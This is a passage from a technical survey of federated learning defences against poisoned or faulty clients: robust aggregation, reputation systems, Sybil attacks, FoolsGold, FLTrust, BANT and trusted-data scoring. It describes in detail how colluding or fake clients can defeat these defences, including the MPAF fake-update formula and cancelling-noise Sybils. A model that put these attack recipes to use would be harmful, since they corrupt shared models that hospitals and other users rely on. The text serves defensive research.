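A client therefore gains weight if its gradient points the same way as the average, and loses weight if its reported loss is high. That seems bad for the sickle cell hospital, whose loss is high because the model doesn't suit its patients yet. It loses influence when its patients most need the model to change. An attacker can avoid the penalty by reporting a loss of zero. Parsa and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for false losses, but it can't restore weight to a hospital that truthfully reports a high loss.

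In tests with 200 clients, FedLAW did well even when 40% were malicious. On CIFAR-10 with flipped labels and moderately different data, it reached 70.5% accuracy, against 62.2% for the best competitor, Bulyan. When attackers reversed their gradients and the data differed more, it reached 59.4%, against 56.2% for the next best method. Against ALIE it only matched the strongest alternatives. These results don't conflict with the breakdown point, because 40% is below the limit if $B^2$ is less than 0.5, and the attacks may not have been the worst possible.

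The experiment also made it easier for unusual clients to find support. Parsa and colleagues divided the clients into ten groups of 20, with one class of image more common in each group. Every client therefore had 19 others with similar data, whereas the sickle cell hospital has none.

### What exclusion costs

Overall accuracy can hide the harm to a minority. If sickle cell patients make up 1% of the test set, a model that is wrong about all of them can still be 99% accurate. An engineer would have to test the model on these patients separately, and the only hospital with enough of them may be the one the server excluded.

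Exclusion also tends to reinforce itself. As the model improves for the other hospitals' patients, their gradients shrink. The excluded hospital's gradient stays large because the model never learns from its data, so the hospital looks more and more like an outlier. Under a reputation system such as Adaptive Federated Averaging, six bad ratings would be enough to block it permanently.

Giving unusual clients more influence also gives attackers more influence. Among the methods that keep one model for everyone, plain averaging treats unusual clients best. It gives the sickle cell hospital the same weight as any other hospital with as much data, but it doesn't protect against a client that sends an enormous vector.

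### When plain averaging is the better choice

Plain averaging does better if bad clients can only mislabel their data. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. Their example is users of a secure email system who mark spam as legitimate to spoil the filter.

A client that computes its gradient correctly from wrong labels can do only limited damage. In softmax regression, a simple classifier, changing one example's label changes that example's gradient by at most $\sqrt2$ times the length of the input. Peng and colleagues assume more generally that no poisoned client's gradient is further than $A$ from the honest average. If a share $\delta$ of the clients is poisoned, the plain average is then off by at most $\delta A$. If one of ten clients is poisoned, this bound is $0.1A$. The trimmed mean's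 bound is 0.92 standard deviations of the honest clients' gradients, so the plain average has the better guarantee if $A$ is less than about nine standard deviations.

When honest clients have different data, a robust rule can do more harm by ignoring an unusual client than mislabelled data would have done under plain averaging. Suppose eight honest clients send 0 and one with unusual data sends 9, so the honest average is 1. A tenth client with false labels sends −3. The plain average of all ten is 0.6, while the median and the trimmed mean are both 0, which is further from the honest average.

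Peng and colleagues prove that averaging has a smaller error bound than the leading robust rules when clients' data differ enough. In that case, no method can improve on averaging's error by more than a constant factor, whatever the share of poisoned clients. Averaging also did better in their experiments, where 10% of clients were poisoned.

Ergisi and colleagues' results for flipped labels partly support this. When clients had similar photographs, plain averaging reached 66.2% accuracy, against 85.2% for mixing combined with the trimmed mean. When their data differed strongly, averaging and the robust method were about equal, at 58.8% and 58.0%. But when these clients also used momentum, the robust method did better, at 63.5% against 55.2%. It also did better on handwriting from different people, where clients differed more in how they wrote than in which characters they had, at 83.5% against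 67.8%. Averaging therefore isn't always better against mislabelling, even when clients differ.

The choice between plain averaging and robust aggregation depends on whether the operator can stop clients from sending arbitrary vectors. Google's new Gboard system stops them by running the training itself. A hospital that runs its own training software can send anything, so plain averaging is safe in that case only if the operator trusts every hospital to follow the procedure.

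## What happens when most clients are dishonest or faulty

Suppose three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and four others are bad. If the four collude and all send −10, the median of the seven updates is −10. If they are faulty in unrelated ways and send −10, −3, 6 and 15, the median is 1.0, the same as the honest clients' average. Bad clients are the majority in both cases, so the outcome also depends on whether they send similar values.

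### Coordinated, scattered and shared-cause majorities

When most clients are dishonest or faulty, they may choose their updates together or err independently, in which case their errors point in different directions. Their errors can also have a shared cause, such as a software bug, a miscalibrated sensor or misleading labelling instructions. These clients mean no harm, but their updates are all skewed the same way, as if they had colluded.

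The table also includes a case in which the same error moves four clients' updates from about 1 to about 3. Krum's $f$ is set to 2, the largest value it allows with seven clients.

| Majority | The four bad updates | Mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | −10, −10, −10, −10 | −5.3 | −10 | −10 |
| Scattered | −10, −3, 6, 15 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Shared cause | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

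When the bad clients agree, both robust rules do worse than the plain mean, because they ignore the honest minority instead of averaging it in. When the bad clients scatter, the median usually works, because some bad updates fall below the honest ones and some above. If each of the four bad updates is equally likely to fall on either side, all four fall on the same side one time in eight, and the median is then a bad update.

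*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to a scattered majority, in which 27 of 30 clients were Byzantine and used seven different attacks in the same round. The coordinate-wise median still reached 75.7% accuracy on handwritten digits and 63.4% on clothing images, compared with 98.6% and 90.0% for plain averaging without attackers. But some of the attacks were mild. One only halved the model's parameters, and another planted a backdoor, which need not affect accuracy on ordinary images.

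Scatter among the attackers did not help every rule or every task. Bulyan, which relies on Krum, fell to chance accuracy on the digits. On traffic signs, the median reached only 0.42% accuracy, worse than random guessing among 43 classes. The attackers were also only partly scattered. There were 27 attackers and seven attacks, so on average nearly four clients used each attack, slightly more than the three honest clients.

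### Honest mistakes with a common source

An experiment by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, shows that very few clients with the same wrong labels can make a model misclassify a digit. Ten honest clients each held the images of one digit, and two more clients held 1s labelled as 7s. The server used plain averaging. The final model classified 96.2% of all 1s as 7s, while its accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. With one mislabelling client instead of two, the model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s.

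The two clients made up a sixth of the total, but they outnumbered honest clients two to one on the digit 1, because only one honest client had any examples of it. Fung and colleagues meant them as attackers, but both could have run the normal training program on wrong labels. Two clinics that misread the same coding guideline would send the same kind of update.

A software bug could make a much larger majority of clients faulty. Suppose an operator ships an app version with a bug that distorts the training data, and phones install it over two weeks. At first, a robust rule discards updates from the few phones with the new version. Once most phones have it, the rule discards updates from those still running the old, correct version. When the operator ships a fix, the first phones to install it look like outliers. If clients have lasting identities and the server uses a reputation system such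 as Adaptive Federated Averaging, these phones would also lose reputation while most others still had the bug. The server could block a new phone six rounds after it joined with the fixed version, but would take longer to block a phone that had earned good verdicts while it had the bug.

This case is hypothetical, but each step follows from how the rules work. The operator has one advantage here because nobody is trying to hide the bug. From a record of app versions, the operator could see that the disagreement between clients matches their versions, but not which version is right.

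### A reputation system that blocks the honest clients

A reputation system can make a coordinated majority permanent. Suppose ten clients train under Adaptive Federated Averaging, which judges clients by their similarity to a weighted average. Six collude and send the vector $u$, while the four honest clients send $-u$. (The method by Muñoz-González and colleagues compares whole models, so applying it to updates is a simplification.)

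In the first round, every client has a reputation of 0.5 and the average is $0.2u$. The colluders' similarity to it is +1 and the honest clients' is −1. The mean similarity is 0.2, the median is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.98. The cut-off is therefore

$$1 - 2 \times 0.98 = -0.96,$$

and the server labels the four honest clients bad. It averages the other six and moves the model by $u$. Plain averaging would have moved it by $0.2u$, so the filter makes the attack five times as strong.

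The verdicts are the same in every round, and the reputations drift apart:

| At the start of round | Colluder's reputation | Honest client's reputation | Colluders' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 75% |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 80% |
| 7 | 0.75 | Blocked | 100% |

A 60% majority has complete control after six rounds, and honest newcomers can't easily end it. If seven honest newcomers were present at once, they would outnumber the colluders, and the server would start to label the colluders bad. But if one honest client joins every two rounds, the server blocks each one after six bad verdicts, so no more than three are ever present at once.

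To the operator, this looks like a success. The remaining clients agree perfectly, the filter flags none of them, and their reputations all climb to 0.97 by round 100. In the log, four clients are recorded as bad and blocked within six rounds, which resembles the results Muñoz-González and colleagues published from tests with at most 30% bad clients.

Bouchiha and Blanc judge a filter by the gap between the average reputations of honest and malicious workers, which was about 0.61 for a filter called FLAME. In the example, the gap is 0.50 after six rounds, but the colluders have the higher reputation. Researchers running a simulation know which group is honest, while an operator can see only that the two groups have different reputations.

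Honest clients may also look worse as the attack proceeds. Jiang and colleagues describe how a server that keeps accepting small malicious changes sends honest clients a poisoned model. The honest clients' next updates are then unusually far from the rest, which helps cruder attacks get through too.

Reputation based on votes has the same weakness. *Federated Learning via Plurality Vote* (2021) proposes FedVote, in which the server treats the result with the most votes as correct and uses it to assess each client's reputation. The paper assumes that at least half of the clients behave normally.

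Adaptive Federated Averaging can fail even when the bad majority's updates don't resemble each other. Suppose six of ten clients are bad and send unrelated random vectors, each as long as an honest update. The four honest updates still agree, so they dominate the average and have a similarity of 0.85 to it, while the bad ones have about 0.21. Because most clients have the low value, the median is 0.21 and the upper cut-off is 0.84, so the server removes the honest clients for being too similar to the average.

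The margins in both examples are narrow, and real updates never agree perfectly. If the colluders' similarities ranged evenly from 0.8 to 1 and the honest clients' were −0.9, the cut-off would be about −0.95, so the server would keep everyone. The takeover is most reliable when similarities vary little within each group.

### One attacker with many identities

An attacker who can create clients doesn't need to recruit them. John Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), argued that in a large network without a central authority to certify identities, nobody can reliably prevent this. A computer knows others only through their messages. To find out whether two identities belong to different machines, it can give both a task at the same time that one machine couldn't complete alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. Douceur shows four ways around such tests:

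- Machines differ in power. The weakest honest phone has to be able to solve the puzzle, so an attacker with 500 times its computing power can pass as 500 clients.
- If the tests don't all happen at the same time, one machine can take them one after another and create any number of identities.
- If accepted members can vouch for new ones, a large enough group of attackers can admit as many false members as it likes. In a group of hospitals that requires two sponsors, two bad hospitals are enough.
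- If members test newcomers at different times, even a weak machine can present a different identity to each set of sponsors. With twelve honest members and two sponsors per newcomer, it can create six.

If each attacker can present $g$ identities, a system that tolerates a share $\varphi$ of bad identities tolerates a smaller share of bad participants. For $\varphi = 0.5$ and $g = 10$, attackers reach half of the identities when they make up one eleventh of the participants, or about 9%. The simpler estimate $\varphi/g$ gives 5%, which is slightly pessimistic because it ignores that false identities also increase the total.

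Douceur's solution is a trusted agency that certifies identities. The operator of a federated learning server can take on this role for twelve hospitals by signing contracts with them. For phones, the operator might rely on cryptographic keys built into the hardware, but then depends on the manufacturer to issue them properly.

### Fake phones

*MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) applied this idea to federated learning. *Back to the Drawing Board* had put the realistic share of malicious clients at 0.1% or less, based largely on the cost of taking over real phones. Cao and Gong reply that an attacker can instead use free emulators, which let one computer run many virtual phones.

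A fake client has no real data and knows only the model that the server sends it. The attacker therefore picks a useless model $w'$, for instance one with random parameters, and every fake client sends

$$\lambda\,(w' - w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the current model and $\lambda$ is a large number, by default a million. All the fake clients pull towards the same useless model in every round. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) calls this the simplest attack of its kind, because it requires the least knowledge and ability.

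Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine clients. With plain averaging, ten fake clients reduced accuracy to random guessing on all three datasets. The trimmed mean was more robust, but on records of customers' purchases, 100 fake clients lowered its accuracy by 32% and 250 lowered it by 49%. Two simpler attacks, random noise and reversing the model's last step, lowered it by at most 4% with 100 fake clients. Cao and Gong suspect these attacks push in different directions from round to round and partly cancel out.

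The trimmed mean failed even though the server knew exactly how many clients were fake. A likely reason is that the fake values all lie at one end of the sorted list, so the server removes them together with an equal number of honest values from the other end. If honest values follow a bell curve, losing the top 100 of 1,000 shifts their mean by about 0.2 standard deviations, and losing the top 250 shifts it by 0.42. The shift is always towards the useless model, so it adds up over the rounds.

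Clipping the updates before applying the trimmed mean didn't solve the problem. With the best clipping limit, accuracy on clothing images was 68% under attack, compared with 85% without an attack. A tighter limit weakened the fake updates but also shrank the honest ones.

Even 250 fake clients are only a fifth of the total. A majority would take 1,001, which seems feasible if virtual phones are cheap. But the experiments simulated only the training and did not test whether a real service would accept virtual phones. Outnumbering Gboard's billion installations would be far harder, although a fake phone can always report that it is idle, charging and online. If genuine phones were available a tenth of the time, 100 million fake ones would match the number available from a billion genuine ones at any moment.

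### FoolsGold treats agreement as a warning

Fung and colleagues designed a defence called FoolsGold for cases where Sybils may outnumber honest clients. Like ProDiGy, it rests on the assumption that honest clients' data differ, so that close agreement suggests collusion. In each round, the server proceeds as follows:

1. It adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every two clients' totals, focusing on the parameters that matter most to the model's output.
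3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client. If client $j$'s highest value exceeds client $i$'s, it reduces the similarity of $i$ to $j$ by the ratio of the two. This "pardoning" protects honest clients that happen to resemble a Sybil.
4. It subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1 and scales the results so that the largest is 1. This gives a provisional weight $\alpha$.
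5. It replaces $\alpha$ with $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + 0.5$, limited to the range from 0 to 1, and uses this to weight the client's update.

Suppose Sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and most honest clients have a similarity of at most 0.2 to any other client. The provisional weights are 0.06 for a Sybil and 1 for a typical honest client. Step 5 reduces the Sybils' weight to zero. Without it, 990 Sybils with a weight of 0.06 each would outweigh ten honest clients.

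Pardoning can also make a large difference. If one honest client has a similarity of 0.7 to the Sybils, its final weight is 0.93 with pardoning and would be zero without it.

In the most extreme test, ten honest clients each held one digit and 990 Sybils labelled 1s as 7s. FoolsGold prevented the attack and kept accuracy high, but without step 5 the attack succeeded. Fung and colleagues also compared FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, which they gave the exact number of Sybils. Multi-Krum failed once Sybils made up more than a third of the clients, because the honest updates varied more than the Sybils' and it discarded the honest ones.

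### Similar honest clients and varied Sybils

Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold can work even when honest clients have similar data. They gave ten honest clients data drawn evenly from all classes, and an attack by five Sybils succeeded on less than 1% of the targeted images. The Sybils were still more alike than the honest clients, and step 4 makes each client's weight relative to the others'. For example, if honest clients have a similarity of 0.7 and Sybils 0.95, the honest clients get full weight and the Sybils get none.

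The weighting fails when one client differs from all the others. Suppose ten honest clients have a similarity of 0.7 to each other, and a lone attacker has a similarity of at most 0.1 to any of them. The attacker's provisional weight is 1 and each honest client's is 0.30. Step 5 reduces the honest clients' weights to zero, so one attacker among eleven clients controls the model. An honest client with unusual data would gain the same control.

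*More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) reports a failure of this kind in models that learn from graphs. With one malicious client, FoolsGold didn't stop the backdoor, and the model also did badly on its original task. The paper suggests that the malicious client received a higher weight than the honest ones. When there were several malicious clients, their updates may have differed too much from each other for FoolsGold to detect them.

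Fung and colleagues acknowledge that FoolsGold can't stop a lone attacker, and suggest combining it with Multi-Krum set to $f=1$. On handwritten digits, the combination stopped a lone attacker and five Sybils at the same time, which neither method could do by itself.

Sybils can also make their updates look less alike. One Sybil adds a random vector to its update and another subtracts the same vector, so the noise cancels when the updates are summed. This attack defeated FoolsGold when FoolsGold compared all parameters, but failed when it compared only the most important 10% or fewer. When it compared only about 1%, honest clients also looked like colluders, and accuracy began to fall.

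A more patient attacker tracks the similarity between its Sybils and sends malicious updates only while that similarity is low. With a similarity limit of 0.01, the attacker needs at least ten Sybils for each honest client whose data oppose the attack, whereas under plain averaging it would only need to outnumber those clients. This may not be much of an obstacle if identities are as cheap as Cao and Gong believe.

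Like the reputation systems, FoolsGold needs individual updates and lasting identities. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) adds that the server has to compare every pair of clients, as with Krum, and that storing their models takes a lot of memory.

### When agreement means honesty

Suppose six of ten clients send nearly identical updates, and the other four send updates that differ from those six and from each other. Krum with $f=3$ selects one of the six updates, while FoolsGold gives the six no weight and uses only the other four. Krum's choice is correct if the six are honest clients with similar data and the four have unrelated faults, but FoolsGold's is correct if the six are Sybils and the four are honest clients with different data.

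The choice depends on whether honest clients or bad clients are likely to be more alike. If all honest clients draw their data from the same source, their updates should be similar, and agreement is evidence of honesty. If their data differ greatly, close agreement is surprising and suggests a common controller. Zhang and colleagues accordingly list FoolsGold as a defence for clients with different data. They list Auror, an older method that trusts the majority cluster, as one for clients with similar data. (Their table also gives FoolsGold an honest-majority requirement, which doesn't fit the test with 990 Sybils.)

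The choice is harder when clients send similar updates because of a shared cause. If seven of twelve hospitals have the same scanner fault, FoolsGold could rightly reduce their influence. But it could do the same to seven hospitals whose updates are similar because they treat similar patients in the same city. The updates alone don't show which cause is responsible, so someone would have to ask the hospitals about their scanners and patients.

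## Judging clients against data the server trusts

In the two-worlds argument, five clients send 1, five send −10, and the server can't tell which group is honest. A server with a hundred examples known to be correct can compute its own update. If that update is 0.8, the server can follow the clients that sent 1, even if only one of the ten did. The server's update is a trusted reference, a standard of comparison that no client can influence. The two-worlds argument assumes that the server has no outside information, so it doesn't apply to a server with trusted data.

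The reference, computed from a hundred examples, only estimates the right update. If its typical error is 0.5, the server can tell an update of 1 from one of −10, but not from one of 1.3. The server no longer needs an honest majority, but its examples must resemble the clients' data closely enough that it can tell good updates from bad ones.

### FLTrust step by step

The best-known method of this kind comes from Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*. They call the trusted examples the root dataset and suggest that the operator collect and label them by hand. A round works as follows:

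1. Each client $i$ trains as usual and sends its update $g_i$.
2. The server trains the same model on the root dataset, which gives its own update $g_0$.
3. The server computes the cosine similarity between $g_i$ and $g_0$ and replaces negative values with zero. This is the client's trust score, $T_i$.
4. It rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$.
5. It takes the mean of the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

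$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i .$$

The table works through an example in which the server's own update is (1, 0) and the third client is an attacker.

| Client | Update | Length | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| 2 | (3, −4) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |
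| 3 | (−100, 0) | 100 | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

The weighted sum is (1, 0) and the scores add up to 1.4, so the model moves by about (0.71, 0). Plain averaging would have moved it by about (−32, −1.1).

Replacing negative scores with zero is essential. If the server kept them and a fourth client also sent (−100, 0), the weighted sum would be (3, 0) but the scores would add up to −0.6. Dividing the first by the second would give (−5, 0), which points backwards. In tests on handwritten digits, skipping this step raised the error rate from 5% to 28% without any attack, and to at least 90% under every attack.

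Every update with a nonzero weight is less than 90 degrees from the server's update and has the same length. The weighted mean is therefore also less than 90 degrees away and no longer than the server's update, however many clients are malicious. But attackers can move the model in a direction nearly perpendicular to the server's update. An update at 80 degrees has a trust score of 0.17, so nine such attackers together have about twice the weight of one honest client with a score of 0.8.

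Cao and colleagues also state a stronger theorem. If the clients' data and the root dataset come from the same distribution, the model's distance from the best parameters should shrink by a fixed factor every round, no matter how many clients are malicious, until it reaches a limit that depends on the size of the root dataset.

The theorem can't be right as printed. For a model with one parameter $w$, the loss $w^2/2$, a learning rate of 0.01 and a root dataset so large that the server's gradient is practically exact, the formula implies that $w$ shrinks by 11% per round. But FLTrust's update is never longer than the server's own, so $w$ can shrink by at most 1% per round. The experiments are better evidence for the method.

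### What FLTrust achieved

The FLTrust experiments used 100 root examples by default, although the number in the abstract is "fewer than 100". For these experiments, Cao and colleagues designed an adaptive attack in which the malicious clients know FLTrust's formula and all the honest updates, and search for the updates that push the model furthest in the wrong direction.

On MNIST-0.1, a set of handwritten digits spread evenly over 100 clients, FLTrust had an error rate of 0.04 with 60% malicious clients, the same as plain averaging without an attack. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 20% malicious clients, FLTrust's error rate was 0.20 under the adaptive attack, compared with 0.82 for the coordinate-wise median. On data from smartphone motion sensors, FLTrust withstood the adaptive attack only when up to about 40% of clients were malicious.

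These results depend on the root dataset resembling the clients' data. The paper tests this by taking a growing share of the root examples from a single class. The table gives the error rates when 20% of clients are malicious. Random guessing would give an error rate of 0.90.

| Share from one class | Digits, no attack | Digits, adaptive attack | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, adaptive attack |
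|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Moderate imbalance did little harm, but beyond a certain point the method failed, and on the photographs it failed even without an attack. When one class makes up 80% of the root images, the other nine share 20 images, or about two each, so the failure may come as much from a lack of examples as from the imbalance. The root images also came from the same collection as the clients' images. The problem might be harder if, for example, the server's trusted X-rays came from a different make of scanner than the clients' X-rays.

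### Scoring an update by how much it lowers the loss

Instead of comparing directions, the server can apply each update to the model and measure the result on its trusted examples. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta proposed this in 2019 under the name Zeno. If a client sends the gradient $g$, the score is

$$\hat f(x) - \hat f(x-\gamma g) - \rho\lVert g\rVert^2 ,$$

where $x$ is the current model, $\hat f$ its loss on the trusted examples and $\gamma$ the step size. The last term penalises long updates. The server drops the clients with the lowest scores and averages the rest, so it needs an estimate of how many clients are bad.

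Computing the loss for every update is slow, so *Zeno++* (2019) approximates the change in loss. For a short step, the loss falls by about $\gamma\, v\cdot g$, where $v$ is the gradient on the trusted examples, and the server can reuse the same $v$ for several updates. FLTrust's cosine similarity is $v\cdot g$ divided by the lengths of the two vectors, so the two methods rely on nearly the same evidence. But Zeno++ judges each update when it arrives, without waiting for the other clients, which a median or Krum can't do because they compare clients' updates with one another.

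*Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) says that Zeno's proof of convergence contains an error. The proof assumes that the new model's loss on the trusted sample equals its true loss on average. That holds for a model chosen in advance, but the server has just used this sample to choose the updates. If ten updates are equally good, the one that looks best on the sample probably does so by chance, and its measured loss is too low.

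### BANT's trust scores

BANT, which Molodtsov and colleagues presented at AAAI in *Bant* (2026), combines the loss test with a memory of earlier rounds. In each round, the server measures how much each client's gradient lowers the loss on the trusted examples, which they call the trial function. It sets negative values to zero and divides each value by the total to get the client's share. The client's new weight is a moving average of its old weight and this share.

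Suppose three clients each have a weight of one third, and their gradients change the trial loss by −0.03, −0.01 and +0.5. Their shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the old weights and the new shares count equally, the updated weights are 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17. The third client keeps some weight from earlier rounds but has no influence in this round, because the server ignores any gradient that raises the trial loss.

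The convergence proof requires only one honest client. If $G$ of $n$ clients are honest, the time to reach a given accuracy grows with $n/G$, so training may take ten times as many rounds when one client in ten is honest as when all ten are. Some error remains if clients' data differ or the trial set is small. The proof covers only convex losses, so it does not apply to neural networks. A variant called AutoBANT avoids this restriction by searching in every round for the weights that minimise the trial loss.

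The requirement of one honest client is weaker than it sounds because the paper treats the server as one of the devices, so the server could be the only honest participant. In that case, the guarantee mostly describes what the server could achieve by training on its own data, provided that these data resemble everyone else's.

Molodtsov and colleagues tested BANT on electrocardiograms from five hospitals, with 100 recordings from a public database as the trial set. The table gives the F1 score for detecting atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Missed cases and false alarms both lower the score, and a perfect score is 1.

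| Method | No attack | Flipped labels, 3 of 5 bad | Reversed gradients, 4 of 5 bad | ALIE, 2 of 5 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Zeno | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| BANT | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| AutoBANT | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

BANT still worked when four of five hospitals were malicious. AutoBANT did worse against label flipping and the ALIE attack, perhaps because its search always gives attackers a small weight.

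FLTrust's poor results are surprising, since a reversed gradient should get a trust score of zero. Molodtsov and colleagues blame a reliance on honest majorities, but FLTrust doesn't assume one. Perhaps the server's 100 recordings from an outside database gave a poor estimate of the correct update direction, which would fit the earlier results on unbalanced root data. BANT also used the scaling from the Adam optimizer, which may explain part of the gap between the two methods.

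### An honest server and one honest client

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler rule. The loss of each client's model is computed on the server's trusted data. The server then splits the losses into a low group and a high group and averages the models in the low group. It doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious.

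They sketch a proof for a server that keeps only the model with the lowest loss on the trusted data. Let $\delta$ be the largest possible gap between a model's loss on that data and its true loss. The chosen model's loss on the trusted data is no higher than that of any honest client's model, so it is no higher than their average. True loss can differ from these measurements by up to $\delta$ for the chosen model and up to $\delta$ for the honest average. The chosen model's true loss is therefore at most the honest models' average true loss plus $2\delta$, even if all clients but one are malicious. The sketch doesn't cover the version they tested, which averages several models.

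Splitting the losses into two groups can also fail when one loss is extreme. If the losses are 0.30, 0.32, 0.90 and 50, the split puts 50 in one group and the rest in the other. An attacker who submits an extremely bad model can therefore hide an accomplice whose model is only moderately bad. Kritharakis and colleagues rule this out by assuming that attackers don't cooperate.

Their experiments used five malicious clients out of ten, so they did not test the case of a single honest client. All clients had similar data. With flipped labels, the method reached 98.4% accuracy on digits, compared with 49.8% for Multi-Krum. On CIFAR-10 photographs, Multi-Krum was slightly ahead, at 65.1% compared with 64.9%. The server had 4,000 to 5,000 trusted images, almost as many as each client had for training.

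### FedGuard's demands on the server

FedGuard, which Jiang and colleagues tested with 27 of 30 clients Byzantine, needs remarkably few trusted examples but a lot of preparation:

- The server needs a clean seed dataset that it may show to everyone, because each client has to add it to its own training data.
- Before training starts, the server trains 100 "shadow" models, some normally and some with known attacks.
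- It then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by comparing their predictions on the seed data with those of a normal reference model.

During training, the server applies this classifier to the clients' models. An honest client's model should predict the seed examples confidently because it was trained on them, while many attacks degrade those predictions.

The seed dataset was 0.01% of the whole, or about seven images for the digits. FedGuard reached 96.2% accuracy on digits and 97.8% on traffic signs, whereas FLTrust reached 26.2% and 3.3%. But FLTrust used the same seed dataset, which was far smaller than the 100 examples it was designed for. A simpler method, which keeps the updates that most reduce the loss on the trusted data, matched FedGuard on the traffic signs but performed at chance level on the digits.

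The attackers in these tests didn't try to exploit FedGuard. Malicious clients also receive the seed data, so they could train correctly on those images and poison everything else. The classifier might also fail to recognise an attack that the server hadn't simulated.

### Voting on a shared benchmark

Some networks have no central server to hold trusted data. For these, *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a public benchmark. After each round, at least three participants test whether a client's update improves the model's accuracy, each on a different part of the benchmark. Their majority vote updates the client's reputation, which uses discounted counts like those described for Adaptive Federated Averaging.

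Evaluators judge each update against the benchmark instead of against the majority of clients, but the verdict still depends on a majority of evaluators. If 20% of participants are malicious and the network picks three evaluators at random, malicious evaluators will be the majority in about 10% of votes.

Honest evaluators make mistakes too. If three evaluators are each wrong 15% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time when their errors are independent, but 15% of the time when they always make the same mistakes. Shared software or an unusually hard set of test images could cause their errors to coincide.

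Jia and colleagues found that two evaluators agreed in 82% of cases, and infer a correlation of about 0.22 between their errors. For two evaluators with an error rate $\eta$ and a correlation $\rho$, the chance of agreement is

$$1 - 2\eta(1-\eta)(1-\rho).$$

With $\eta = 0.15$, agreement of 82% gives a correlation of about 0.29, a little higher than the reported value. But independent evaluators who are each wrong 10% of the time would also agree in 82% of cases, so the agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two situations. With independent errors of 10%, a vote among three evaluators gives the wrong verdict about 3% of the time. In the correlated case it is wrong about 9% of the time, if we model the correlation by letting all three share one verdict in 29% of cases. Under that model, a hundred evaluators would still be wrong about 4% of the time.

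The reputations can tolerate some wrong verdicts. In a test on CIFAR-10 where 20% of the participants reversed their updates, the system reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for FLTrust, which used a central server, and 71.4% for the next best decentralised method. Jia and colleagues rightly warn against reading much into such small gaps between single runs. They also acknowledge that participants could tune their updates to the public benchmark, or behave well until they have a good reputation.

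### Paying strangers for useful updates

A live network already scores contributors in a similar way. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Gauntlet, a system on the Bittensor blockchain that pays anyone who contributes useful updates to a language model. They used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds without approving participants in advance.

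Validators apply a contributor's update to the model and measure how much the loss falls on a random part of the training data. The results vary a lot from round to round, and a validator can test only about five contributors at a time. The system therefore converts the results into rankings and keeps a long-term rating of each contributor, similar to a chess rating. It averages the updates from the 15 contributors with the best overall scores, giving each equal weight.

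This test alone wouldn't stop someone from copying another contributor's update, so Gauntlet assigns each contributor its own portion of the data in every round. An honest contributor's update should lower the loss more on its assigned portion than on other data, while a copied update shows no such difference on the copier's portion. Gauntlet multiplies each contributor's rating by a moving average of these comparisons, so a persistent copier gets a score near zero.

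A contributor's payment grows with the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score. Someone with ten graphics processors should therefore earn more by running one strong contributor than ten weak ones, which discourages Sybils.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could do damage in the first round before its score falls, or behave in ways the scores don't detect. To limit the damage, they rescale all updates to equal length. The validators also have to be trustworthy. Each puts up a deposit it can lose for dishonest behaviour, but in this version the validator with the largest deposit chose the list of top contributors.

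The same group later used Gauntlet when training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words). *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, an older model of similar size that Meta trained in its own data centres. The filter evidently worked well enough for the people who joined, but it is harder to tell how well it would work against a determined attacker, because these contributors had a financial reason to be useful.

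Gauntlet can check contributors this closely because the training data aren't private. The validators can draw examples from the same collection as the contributors, whereas a server that works with hospitals can't.

### Objections to trusted data

The most obvious objection is that the data may not exist or may be private. Only specialists can label medical scans, for example. The methods differ widely in how much they need:

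| Method | Trusted data in the tests | Largest share of bad clients tested |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 100 examples | 95% |
| BANT | 500 photographs or 100 electrocardiograms | 80% |
| Loss-based clustering | 4,000 to 5,000 images | 50% |
| FedGuard | About 7 images for digits | 90% |
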